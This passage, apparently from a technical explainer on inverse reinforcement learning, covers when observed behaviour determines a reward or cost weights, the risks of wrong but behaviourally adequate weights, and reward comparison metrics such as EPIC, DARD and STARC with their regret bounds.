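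### Why the ambiguity is harmless in the same environment

An observer who wants to choose good actions in the original environment can safely use any of the compatible rewards. Shaping subtracts the average potential of the starting state from every policy's expected return, and successor redistribution leaves expected returns unchanged. The difference in expected return between any two policies is therefore the same under the learned reward as under the true one. A policy that is best for the learned reward is also best for the true reward, so following it loses no true reward, which means its regret is zero.

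This lets a learner improve on a noisy demonstrator. In the two rooms, an agent that starts in B and copies the 71 per cent policy collects an expected 7.4 in true reward. A perfect optimiser that plans with the shaped reward in the table moves to B for the reward of 9, then stays to avoid the penalty for leaving. If it starts in B, it collects the full 10 in true reward, even though the reward it plans with is wrong for three of the four actions. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on where the noise comes from. In the economists' model, the apparent mistakes are responses to rewards that the observer cannot see, and an agent that never leaves B misses those rewards.

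A reward can be good enough for choosing actions but not for judging how good a situation is. Under the shaped reward, a perfect optimiser's values are 9 in A and 0 in B, while the true values are 9 and 10. Someone who used the learned values to decide where to put the agent would choose room A when B is better, even if the environment hadn't changed.

The protection also ends when the environment changes, because the shaping term γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) depends on both the discount factor and the transition law. A term that cancels under one set of dynamics may not cancel under another. For the same reason, observing the agent in a suitably different second environment can remove most of the remaining ambiguity about the reward.

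### Continuous states and actions

Cao and colleagues' theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions. They expected it to extend, with some technical care, to continuous problems, such as a robot arm with joint angles and motor torques. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves it for very general state and action spaces, assuming bounded rewards and tasks of a fixed length.

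Trajectories determine a soft-optimal agent's reward only up to potential shaping and changes on sets of states and actions that the agent has zero probability of encountering. For example, a robot arm has zero probability of stopping at any one exact angle, so changing the reward at that angle alone does not affect the distribution of trajectories. These zero-probability sets are the same for every soft-optimal agent in a given environment, whatever its reward, so the observer does not need to know the reward to identify them.

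Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Changing the weights leaves the behaviour the same exactly when the resulting change in reward is a potential shaping, again ignoring events of zero probability. If no change of weights produces a potential shaping, the behaviour determines the weights uniquely.

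## Cost weights that are wrong but reproduce the behaviour

A soft-optimal agent's behaviour can determine its cost weights uniquely, but only with unlimited data and the right list of features. Researchers who study how people walk or reach usually have a few smooth movements, recorded with sensor error, and a list of features they chose themselves. They estimate the weights, compute the optimal movement for those weights, and compare it with the recording.

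A close match shows that the weights are behaviourally adequate, meaning they reproduce or nearly reproduce the demonstrated behaviour in the environment where the researcher estimated them. Adequate weights can still be incorrect, meaning they differ from the demonstrator's own weights by more than a common positive factor.

### A perfect fit with the wrong weights

Suppose an agent chooses a position x on a line to minimise

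w1(x − 1)² + w2(x + 1)² + w3x²

The three features are the squared distances from targets at 1, −1 and 0. Setting the derivative to zero gives the agent's best position:

x = (w1 − w2)/(w1 + w2 + w3)

If the true weights are (3, 1, 0), the agent goes to 2/4 = 0.5. The weights (2, 0, 2) also give 2/4 = 0.5. An observer who infers (2, 0, 2) predicts the agent's position exactly, but wrongly concludes that the agent cares about the target at 0 and ignores the one at −1.

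Now the first target moves from 1 to 3. The best position becomes (3w1 − w2)/(w1 + w2 + w3), which is 2.0 for the true weights and 1.5 for the inferred ones. Under the true weights, the cost is 3 × 1 + 9 = 12 at 2.0 and 3 × 2.25 + 6.25 = 13 at 1.5. Using the wrong weights added no cost before the move, but now it adds 1.

Noise in the agent's choices would not have exposed the error. With the original targets, the true cost expands to 4x² − 4x + 4 and the inferred cost to 4x² − 4x + 2. These differ by a constant, so noisy agents with these two costs would make the same mistakes equally often. Because (x − 1)² + (x + 1)² = 2x² + 2, the observer can subtract 1 from each of the first two weights and add 2 to the third without changing the difference in cost between any two positions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's condition for unique weights excludes cases like this.

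### Where wrong weights come from

As with rewards, some of the error is only a difference in units, so researchers fix the scale of the weights by convention, for example by making them add up to 1. This is harmless unless the convention rules out the true weights. An observer who sets w3 to 1 can never recover (3, 1, 0), because its third weight is 0.

Correlated features are a more serious problem. The three squared distances above are exactly dependent, but features that only tend to rise and fall together can cause similar trouble. *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (Rebula, Schaal and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of squared torque and cubed torque. A less obvious pair is jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) and the rate of change of torque. Force is proportional to acceleration, so a movement with low jerk tends to have slowly changing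 torque.

In *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2025) saw the effect in simulation. They computed an optimal reach for a two-joint arm, added 0.1 to 10 degrees of noise to each joint's path, and estimated the weights of five features from the noisy paths. At most noise levels the estimated weights were close to the truth. At some levels they were well off, but the arm's path still matched. They attribute this to correlated features, such as joint velocity and joint jerk, because moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the optimal movement.

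The cost may also be nearly flat around its minimum. In the one-dimensional example, stopping at 0.6 instead of 0.5 raises the true cost from 3 to 3.04, or about 1 per cent, and a person has little reason to avoid such a small loss. But if the observer knows that w3 is zero and treats 0.6 as exactly optimal, the observer infers that the ratio of w1 to w2 is 4, when the true ratio is 3.

Sensor noise can mislead the observer in the same way, and how badly depends on the method. One popular method looks for the weights under which the recording comes closest to satisfying the mathematical conditions for an optimum. It is fast because it never computes an optimal movement. However, a noisy recording is not optimal for any weights, and Bečanović and colleagues cite earlier work that found large errors with only 0.1 degrees of noise. The slower method computes the optimal movement for each candidate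 set of weights and compares it with the recording. Bečanović and colleagues developed a version of this method that gives equivalent results about 15 times faster, in roughly half a second instead of eight.

Some movements contain no information about a weight. A system at its equilibrium satisfies the conditions for an optimum whatever the weights are, so recording it for longer does not help identify them.

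Rebula and colleagues also warn that an observer can mistake a constraint for a preference. Suppose an agent has weights (1, 0, 0) and wants to reach the target at 1, but a wall stops it at 0.5. An observer who doesn't know about the wall can explain the behaviour perfectly with (3, 1, 0), as though the agent were also drawn towards −1. Without the wall, the agent goes to 1, but the observer still predicts 0.5. The opposite mistake is to give the model a constraint that the demonstrator never faced. That constraint may account for behaviour that the weights should explain, or prevent the model from reproducing the movement.

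The list of features can include an irrelevant feature or omit a relevant one, and the one-dimensional example shows both errors. If the list contains only (x − 1)² and (x + 1)², a position of 0.5 correctly implies that w1 is three times w2. Adding the irrelevant feature x², with weight w3, allows a whole range of other answers, including (w1, w2, w3) = (2, 0, 2). If the list includes x² but omits (x + 1)², w1 must equal w3, so the observer will infer the wrong weights even though they fit the behaviour perfectly.

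### A test based on the conditions for an optimum

The observer can check whether the data determine the weights. At the best position the derivative of the total cost is zero. At x = 0.5 the derivatives of the three features are −1, 3 and 1, so

−w1 + 3w2 + w3 = 0

This equation is linear in the weights. Fixing the scale leaves two unknowns and only one equation, and seeing the agent return to 0.5 produces the same equation again. If the observer also sees the agent go to 2.0 after the target moves to 3, the derivatives there are −2, 6 and 4, so −2w1 + 6w2 + 4w3 = 0. The two equations together imply that w3 = 0 and w1 = 3w2, which are the true weights up to scale.

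In a movement, each action also affects later costs, including costs after the recording ends. Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, handle this with what they call the recovery matrix. They start from the conditions that every state and control input on an optimal trajectory must satisfy. Besides the weights, these conditions contain unknown numbers called costates, which measure how a small change in the state at one moment would affect the costs that follow. Every condition is linear in the weights and costates, and the recorded trajectory, the features and the dynamics supply the coefficients. Eliminating all the costates except the ones at the end of the recording leaves

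H [ω; λ] = 0

Here ω is the list of r weights and λ is the list of n remaining costates, one for each state variable. These costates represent the influence of everything that happens after the recording stops. The recovery matrix H has one row for each control input at each recorded step.

The rank of H is the number of independent equations it contains. If the list includes every feature the agent cares about, the true weights and costates solve the system, and so does any multiple of them, so the rank cannot exceed r + n − 1. If the rank reaches r + n − 1, there are no other solutions, and the observer recovers the weights up to scale, with zero weight on any irrelevant features. A two-joint arm has four state variables (two angles and two velocities) and two torques. With two features, the required rank is 5, so the observer needs at least three recorded steps.

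Jin and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the dynamics, recording more steps never lowers the rank. But if two different sets of weights explain the entire movement, the rank stays below the required value no matter how long the recording is. If the list of features lacks a relevant one, more data will usually raise the rank to r + n. Zero is then the only solution, so the observer can tell that something is missing.

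With too little data, a feature set can pass the test even though a feature is missing. In the example without (x + 1)², the single observation at 0.5 gives −w1 + w3 = 0. The test requires only one equation for two weights, so it is passed, but the resulting weights are wrong. Only the second observation, which gives −2w1 + 4w3 = 0, contradicts those weights.

Noise usually makes the equations slightly inconsistent, which gives the matrix H full rank. Jin and colleagues therefore compare the two smallest singular values of H rather than relying on its rank. These values measure how closely the best solution and the next best in an independent direction satisfy the equations. They accept the estimate when the second-smallest value is at least 100 times the smallest.

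In a simulated control problem with three weights and 100 steps, this method found the right weights after about 20 steps, wherever the recording began. Methods that ignored costs beyond the recording needed 25 steps if the recording began at step 1 and 60 if it began at step 3. With later starts, they settled on weights of (0.018, −0.382, 0.924) until the recording reached the end of the trajectory, when the true weights were (0.507, 0.845, 0.169). The negative weight would mean that the cost fell as one of the state variables moved away from zero.

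Jin and colleagues also simulated a two-joint arm that minimised a weighted sum of its two squared torques. Adding the cubes and fourth powers of the torques to the list of features raised the average recording length needed from 101 steps to 414, but the recovered weights remained accurate to within about 0.3 per cent. This seems to conflict with Rebula and colleagues' warning about squares and cubes, but the recordings in this test were nearly perfect, and such recordings can contain enough information to separate two similar features even when realistic ones do not. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.0001, or about 0.006 degrees for an angle in radians, while the smallest noise that Bečanović and colleagues tried was 0.1 degrees.

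### What a linear-quadratic controller reveals

Kalman's original inverse problem is the best understood case. The dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, with a matrix Q that weights products of the state variables and a matrix R that weights products of the control inputs. The best controller multiplies the current state by a fixed set of numbers called the gain. An observer can learn at most the gain from the controller's behaviour, and different costs can produce the same gain.

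A cart has position p and velocity v. Each step adds v to its position and the control input u to its velocity, and the controller must bring it to rest at 0. The cost per step is p² + v² + u², without discounting. Adding half the increase in squared position to each step's cost is a potential shaping. Since the next position is p + v, the added amount is ((p + v)² − p²)/2 = pv + v²/2. These amounts sum to minus half the squared starting position for every controller that brings the cart to rest at 0. The costs p² + v² + u² and p² + pv + 1.5v² + u² therefore have the same optimal controller, even though the weight on v² is 1.5 times as large in the second.

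The result for the cart is typical. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) gives conditions under which a second matrix Q produces the same gain. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) shows that, for tasks of fixed length, the matrices Q that produce a given controller consist of one solution plus any combination of certain fixed changes, as long as the result is still a valid cost. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) treats both shaping and scale as sources of ambiguity. To get a unique solution, it restricts the structure of the cost matrices and fixes their scale.

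A common restriction allows the cost to include squares of the state variables but no products of two different ones. This removes the ambiguity for the cart, since the shaped cost contains the product pv. But the restriction is an assumption about the controller that its behaviour cannot confirm.

Even with this restriction, one trajectory may not reveal the whole gain. Islam, Herrmann and Carrasco (2024), in *Solvability of the Inverse Optimal Control problem based on the minimum principle*, studied systems with two state variables. Some of these systems return to rest without oscillating, and from certain starting points the ratio between the two variables stays fixed as they shrink, so an observer sees only how the controller responds to that ratio. Islam and colleagues prove that neither of the two standard methods they examined can recover the weights from such a trajectory.

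An oscillating system provides more information because it passes through many ratios, but a method can still recover the wrong weights from it. In one example, a method that let every optimality condition hold approximately came close to the true weights, while a method that enforced some of the conditions exactly ended up far from them, using the same trajectory. Wrong weights therefore don't prove that the data were uninformative.

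Many engineering controllers plan a short distance ahead, carry out the first action and then plan again. For these controllers, *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) reduces finding the costs that fit the observed behaviour to solving a system of polynomial equations. If the system has finitely many solutions, the observer can list every cost that fits. Otherwise, a continuum of costs fits. The problem is simpler if the weights Q and R are known and only linear terms, which shift the controller's target, are unknown. These terms affect behaviour only by adding a constant to each control input, so the observer cannot determine more unknown terms than there are inputs.

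### A simulated walker

Nobody knows the true weights for real people, so Rebula and colleagues tested their method on simulated walking, using weights they had chosen. Their walker moved in a vertical plane and had a torso, two thighs and two shanks, with motors at the hips and knees. Its cost combined squared hip torque, squared knee torque and the rate of change of torque. They computed optimal steps for four sets of weights, one with all three equal and three that each emphasised a different feature, then tried to recover the weights from a single step.

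The method begins with a set of random variations on the demonstrated step, adjusted so that the walker could physically perform them. It looks for weights that give the demonstrated step a lower cost than all the variations, computes the best step for those weights, adds this step to the set and repeats the process up to 25 times. It then returns the weights that produced the step closest to the demonstration, since the true weights would not be known in a real application.

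When the method had the right model and the right features, the mean error in the weights was below 1 per cent, both at the usual walking speed and at a faster one. Rebula and colleagues then introduced four faults, one at a time:

- noise in the recorded step, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of each signal's range
- a model with legs 10 per cent too heavy
- a model that had to walk 10 per cent faster than the demonstration
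- three distractor features that the walker did not care about: torso angle, departure from a set step length, and the height of the swinging foot

The distractor features caused the largest errors in the weights, but the reproduced steps were still very accurate. Their trajectory error was about a tenth of that under the other three faults, and similar to that of the faster walk under ideal conditions. The large weight errors arose when the three true weights were equal. The method had tested weights close to the true ones, but discarded them because a combination that gave substantial weight to distractors fitted the step slightly better.

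Noise led to the worst trajectory error of any condition but the smallest weight error of the four faults. The fit was poor because no feasible step could reproduce the random jitter in the recording. Rebula and colleagues suggest that restricting the comparison to feasible steps smoothed out the noise and let the method find the underlying weights. Judging these two tests by trajectory error would therefore favour the distractor weights, even though the weights from the noise test were more accurate.

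The study covers one simple walker and three true features, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. The reversal still shows that closeness of fit does not measure how accurate the weights are.

### Do human movement costs carry over?

If people have a stable sense of effort, weights estimated in one task should predict their movements in another. Researchers still build on this idea. *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction* estimates a cost of time from wrist movements people make alone, as part of a model of how they move when working in pairs.

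Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues (2013) tested the idea directly in *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs*. Eight people pushed or pulled a fixed handle to steer a cursor up and down as it crossed a screen towards a target. The points for hitting the target stayed the same, but the dynamics changed. In some blocks of trials, the middle of the screen was the edge of a virtual cliff, and a strong force pulled the cursor down if it dropped below the edge. Other blocks added random disturbances to the cliff.

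Berniker and colleagues estimated each person's costs from the block without a cliff or disturbances. They set the penalty for missing the target to match the actual points, which fixed the scale, and allowed only squares of single variables in the cost. They then computed the best behaviour for those costs in the other blocks and compared it with the person's actual behaviour on four measures: the cursor's peak and mean distance above the middle of the screen, and the strongest push and pull. With eight people, this gave 32 comparisons per block.

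| Block | Mean distance, people | Mean distance, predicted | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cliff | 1.80 cm | 1.65 cm | 19 of 32 |
| Cliff | 2.06 cm | 2.19 cm | 25 of 32 |
| Cliff, small disturbances | 3.73 cm | 5.33 cm | 29 of 32 |
| Cliff, large disturbances | 4.99 cm | 6.69 cm | 27 of 32 |

The model correctly predicted that people would stay further from the cliff as the disturbances grew, but it overestimated the distance. Berniker and colleagues concluded that they could neither confirm nor rule out a constant sense of effort. The main reason for caution is that the model already differed from the people on 19 of 32 comparisons in the block used to fit it (first row of the table), so the costs were not fully adequate even there. Later failures could mean that people's costs changed, that the form of the cost was wrong from the start, or that people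 had not yet learned the best way to handle the cliff. With 200 trials per person in each block, even a small difference could be statistically significant.

Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report a more positive result. They reanalysed recordings of 15 people reaching for a bar from five starting postures, using seven candidate features and weights that could change during the movement. One set of time-varying weights for all people and postures gave average joint-angle errors of 7.8 to 18.0 degrees, depending on the posture. The fixed weights from an earlier analysis gave errors of 12.0 to 20.2 degrees. Averaged over the five postures, the improvement is about 20 per cent. (The abstract gives 27 per cent, but the overall average behind that figure does not match the results for the individual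 postures.)

The earlier analysis concluded that energy was a major part of what people minimise, while Mehrdad and colleagues find that joint acceleration dominates. They argue that the earlier weights fitted so poorly that many other combinations would have done equally well, so the data could not support the conclusion about energy. This criticism is fair, but their own weights are open to it too, because they give errors of up to 18 degrees.

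A single movement also cannot determine all the weights that Mehrdad and colleagues estimate. They divide each movement into windows of about two time steps and estimate seven weights in each window, or about three and a half weights per step. The arm has only two torques at each step, so a single movement supplies only about two equations per step. The shared weights have to fit five postures at once, which is a stronger test. They also fit velocities in addition to positions, which they expect to reduce the ambiguity. They have not yet tested the weights on full three-dimensional reaching.

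Berniker and colleagues point out that for any movement, there is a cost function that explains it, since the cost could be the distance from the movement the person made. The interesting question is therefore whether a cost function predicts movements that the researcher did not use to estimate it.

### Matching features without finding the weights

Wrong weights need not matter if the aim is only to perform well in the original environment. Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave a guarantee of this kind in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, w · φ(s). A policy's expected return is then w · μ, where μ is the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted totals of the features.

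Suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations μ_L are within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. For any weights w, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|w · μ_E − w · μ_L| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ_E − μ_L‖ ≤ ε‖w‖

If the weight vector has a length of at most 1, the two returns differ by at most ε. This holds for every such weight vector, including the expert's, so the learner doesn't need to know the expert's weights.

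The algorithm repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert outperforms all the learner's policies so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. When the margin falls below ε, some random mixture of the learner's policies comes within ε of the expert's feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng stress that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the weights at each stage to a classifier that separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's attempts. Weights that separate the two need not resemble what the expert wants.

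In the one-dimensional example, agents with weights (3, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 2) both choose 0.5, where the features equal 0.25, 2.25 and 0.25. Their choices therefore have the same cost under any weights, so the error in the inferred weights does no harm.

The guarantee covers only the training environment because feature expectations depend on the transition law and the discount factor as well as the policy. In the two-room example, the features are the discounted time spent in each room. Starting from A, the expert's totals are 1 for A and 9 for B, and a learner that copies the expert's policy matches them. After the rewiring, the copied policy gives totals of 10 and 0, while the expert would change its actions and still get 1 and 9.

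The learner could keep its final weights and plan again, but the guarantee never applied to the weights. If the first target in the one-dimensional example moves to 3, planning with the weights (2, 0, 2) leads to 1.5, where the features are 2.25, 6.25 and 2.25. The expert chooses 2.0, where the features are 1, 9 and 4. The features no longer match, so whether the learner does as well as the expert now depends on the true weights.

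## How to measure whether an error in the reward matters

A learned reward almost never equals the true one exactly, so an observer needs a way to tell which errors change behaviour. The Euclidean distance between the two lists of reward values can rank errors in the wrong order. In the two-room example, the true reward is (0, 0, 1, 1) for staying in A, switching from A, staying in B and switching from B. The shaped reward from the earlier table, (0, 9, 0, −9), leads to the same behaviour even though its distance from the true reward is √(9² + 1² + 10²) ≈ 13.5. The negated reward, (0, 0, −1, −1), is only √8 ≈ 2.8 from the true one, but an agent with that reward heads for A instead of B.

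*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that the problem is general. Multiplying a reward by a large number moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. Two opposite rewards can also be arbitrarily close if both are small.

Regret is what matters to someone who acts on a learned reward. It is J(π*) − J(π̂), where J(π) is the expected discounted true reward of policy π, π* is the best policy for the true reward, and π̂ is the best policy for the learned one. In the two-room example, the shaped reward has a regret of 0. The negated reward has a regret of 9 from either room, because the agent earns 0 instead of 9 if it starts in A, and 1 instead of 10 if it starts in B.

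The direct way to measure regret is to train an agent on the learned reward and score it with the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It often takes a lot of computation, and a bad score may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. A good score applies only to the environment where the agent was tested. Researchers have therefore looked for distances that can be computed from the rewards alone and still bound the regret. Computing such a distance also requires the true reward or a good substitute, so these distances are mainly used in benchmarks and in proofs about learning algorithms.

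### The quotient distance

Potential shaping does not affect behaviour, so it makes sense to remove it before measuring anything. The quotient distance between r and r′ is the smallest Euclidean distance that remains after adding the best-chosen shaping term to their difference:

d(r, r′) = min over Φ of ‖r − r′ + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)‖

In the two rooms, the best potential reduces the true reward to about (−0.47, 0.02, 0.47, −0.02), which has a length of 0.67. The shaped reward reduces to the same four numbers, so its quotient distance from the true reward is 0. The negated reward reduces to their negatives, so its distance is 1.34. Doubling every reward gives a distance of 0.67, which is appropriate for a soft-optimal agent because it makes fewer mistakes when rewards are scaled up.

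Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this distance bounds the loss from both sides:

(σ/2) d² ≤ loss ≤ (1/2η) d²

The loss is how much reward plus entropy bonus a soft-optimal agent gives up by following the policy for the wrong reward, measured as a discounted average per step. The upper bound guarantees that a learned reward at a small quotient distance causes only a small loss. Inverse reinforcement learning needs the lower bound, which implies that if the demonstrator's behaviour is nearly optimal for the learned reward, that reward must be close to the true one, apart from shaping.

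How much this is worth depends on the constants. Write H for 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, and ν for the smallest share of discounted time that any policy spends in any state. With the usual entropy bonus, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the bounds hold with

η = λν/H²

σ = ν exp(−2R_max H/λ) / (2D|S||A|^(2+H))

where R_max is the largest absolute reward under consideration and D is the largest distance between two candidate rewards. The formula for σ assumes that λ is below D.

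Suppose rewards in the two rooms lie between −1 and 1, λ = 1, and the agent is equally likely to start in either room. Then H = 10, ν = 0.05 and D = 4, and the loss is between 0.0000000000000008 d² and 1,000 d². The actual loss from using the negated reward is 0.38 per step, or about 0.21 d². These constants cover the worst case, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave it as an open question when they can be improved.

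The lower constant is tiny because an agent with a low temperature hardly ever takes a bad action, so making that action even worse changes its reward a lot but barely changes the agent's behaviour. Doubling the rewards in the two rooms moves them by 0.67 at any temperature, but an agent that follows the policy for the doubled reward loses 0.06 per step at λ = 1 and only about 0.00001 at λ = 0.1. So if a demonstrator does almost perfectly under the learned reward, an observer can't conclude much about how far that reward is from the true one. The exponential comes from the usual entropy bonus. With Tsallis entropy instead, σ shrinks only with the cube of the horizon.

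For a perfect optimiser, the lower bound no longer holds, because doubling the rewards causes no loss. The loss is still at most 2d, a bound proportional to the distance rather than its square.

### EPIC and its regret bound

Computing the quotient distance requires the transition law, and the distance treats a change of scale as an error. Gleave and colleagues wanted a measure that ignores scale and works without the dynamics. Their Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, first puts each reward into a standard form. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and landing in a random next state, and let m̄ be the average of m(s) over all states. The standard form is

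C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

Raising the potential of s lowers R(s,a,s′) and m(s) by the same amount, so the change cancels. A change in the potential of s′ also cancels. The true reward in the two rooms has m(A) = 0, m(B) = 1 and m̄ = 0.5. Its standard form is 0.45 for any transition that ends in B and −0.45 for any that ends in A. The shaped reward has the same standard form, as long as the shaping formula is also applied to transitions that never happen.

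EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the rewards don't need to be normalised separately. The distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of using one reward in place of another is at most

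16K ‖R‖ (1 − γ)^(-1) × EPIC distance

Here ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K is a coverage constant. At every time step, no transition may be more than K times as common under either reward's optimal policy as it is in the coverage distribution. The transition law affects the bound only through K, so the guarantee extends to untested environments, as long as the optimal policies there use only transitions that the coverage distribution includes. None of the measures described below has a guarantee that extends this way.

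The bound is loose. If the coverage distribution is uniform over all eight conceivable transitions in the two rooms, K can be as large as 8. The bound then multiplies the reward's size and the distance by 1,280, although regret in the two rooms can't exceed 9. In practice EPIC did better than its bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues tested four learned rewards in a maze, then again after moving the wall. The two with distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward produced agents about as good as one trained on the true reward, in both mazes. The two with distances of 0.57 and 0.78 produced poor agents in both.

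### DARD and the problem of impossible transitions

To compute m(s), EPIC has to evaluate the reward on transitions between arbitrary pairs of states, most of which never appear in the data used to learn a reward. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room, for which a learned reward is likely to be arbitrarily wrong. In a simulated robot-arm task, they compared a reward fitted to numerical labels with one fitted to preferences between pairs of trajectories. The preference reward had a slightly smaller EPIC distance to the true reward (0.165 against 0.182), but agents trained on it scored 33, compared with 82 for agents trained on the reward fitted to labels.

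Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), keeps the correlation but draws next states from a model of the environment when it computes the averages. By this measure, the label-trained reward was closer, at 0.050 against 0.064, and the ranking was the same when the model was learned. DARD assumes the dynamics will stay much the same after the comparison. It also works badly where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as in a robot task with very short time steps, because it then mostly measures noise. Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a regret bound for DARD.

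### STARC and bounds on both sides

Neither EPIC nor DARD removes successor redistribution, like the change in the earlier sticking-door example. A measure of behavioural difference for a known environment should ignore such redistribution.

The *STARC* paper defines a family of distances that do ignore it (the name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison). One version of the standard form begins by fixing any policy π, such as choosing actions at random, and computing its value function V^π under the reward in question. The standard form is then

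c(R)(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γV^π(s′)] − V^π(s)

This is the amount by which taking action a once, then returning to π, beats following π throughout. When actions are random, rooms A and B have values of 4.5 and 5.5 under the true reward, and 4.5 and −4.5 under the shaped one. Both rewards have the same standard form, which is 0.45 for heading to B and −0.45 for heading to A. STARC then divides each standard form by its size and measures the distance between the results. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a version that picks the shortest equivalent reward as the standard form and halves the final distance, so that it also runs from 0 to 1.

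The table gives each reward's distance from the true two-room reward under each measure. It includes a "button" reward, which is 1 for pressing "switch" in A or "stay" in B and 0 otherwise. EPIC weights all eight conceivable transitions equally, while DARD uses only the four that can happen.

| Reward | Euclidean | Quotient | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped | 13.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
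| Negated | 2.8 | 1.34 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubled | 1.4 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Button | 1.4 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

The button reward is harmless in the original rooms, and STARC correctly gives it a distance of 0. Only EPIC clearly indicates that the reward could cause problems if someone rewired the rooms. This result depends on the coverage distribution, since EPIC's distance is also 0 over the four real transitions.

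Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below. Take any two policies π₁ and π₂ such that the learned reward rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁. The true reward lost by moving from π₁ to π₂ is at most

U × (best possible return − worst possible return) × distance

where U depends on the environment but not on the rewards. For some such pair of policies, the loss is also at least the same expression with a smaller constant L in place of U. Any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors, so in this sense there is nothing better to find. The theorem guarantees only that the constants exist, and they need not be moderate.

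Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives neither bound under this definition. Rewards for transitions that never happen are enough to make both fail. Pressing "stay" in A never leads to B, so adding a million to the true reward for that transition leaves behaviour unchanged. The new reward is nevertheless at an EPIC distance of 0.69 from the original, so a large distance does not imply a large regret. Adding the million to both the true reward and its negation reduces the distance between them from 1 to about 0.000002. The agents optimising these two rewards still head for different states, one for B and the other for A, so a small distance does not imply a small regret either.

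This is consistent with the bound that Gleave and colleagues proved, which is proportional to the size of the reward, including the million. The *STARC* definition instead compares the loss with the range of returns that the agent could actually get, which excludes the million. For a known environment, the range is the better comparison, since a loss of 9 out of a possible 9 is the worst possible result, however large the reward for impossible events. The case for using the range is weaker when the environment is unknown. If the impossible transition became possible, both agents would pursue the million, and a small EPIC distance between their rewards would be accurate. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that EPIC gives no lower bound, and that no distance could give one in every environment. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same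 and regret is always zero.

DARD has a similar flaw. It is meant to account for the environment's dynamics, but one of its averages can still include impossible transitions. Skalse and colleagues construct a three-state environment in which two rewards agree on every possible transition but have a positive DARD distance.

They also compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance based on V^π. Measuring size and distance by absolute values instead of squares raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. The test suits STARC because it measures regret in the same environment that supplies the transition law. The results also depend on the choice of norms, since a variant of EPIC with different norms had a correlation of only 0.052.

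These measures are harder to use in large environments, where they all have to be estimated from samples. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy at 0.90, when the right answer was 0. They estimated the distance to the negated reward at 1.71, so the estimates ranked the two rewards correctly despite being inaccurate. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that computing V^π can take about as much work as training a policy, which reward distances were supposed to avoid. They also find that EPIC and DARD become unreliable when the sample covers few transitions. In a ten-by-ten grid where the agent moves one square at a time, fewer than 400 of at least 10,000 conceivable transitions can occur.

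### Why a small training error can hide a large regret

A learner can also measure a reward's average error on held-out data. This average is a poor predictor of regret because the data come from one policy and the agent will follow another. Optimisation makes the mismatch worse because an agent that maximises the learned reward seeks out places where that reward is high, including places where it is high by mistake.

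To see what a guarantee would take, write Ĵ for expected return under the learned reward and split the regret into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle part is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy for the learned reward. The regret is therefore at most the amount by which the learned reward undervalues π* plus the amount by which it overvalues π̂. Let ε be the average absolute error on the data. If neither policy spends more than K times as large a share of its discounted time on any state and action as the data do, each part is at most Kε/(1 − γ), and

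regret ≤ 2Kε/(1 − γ)

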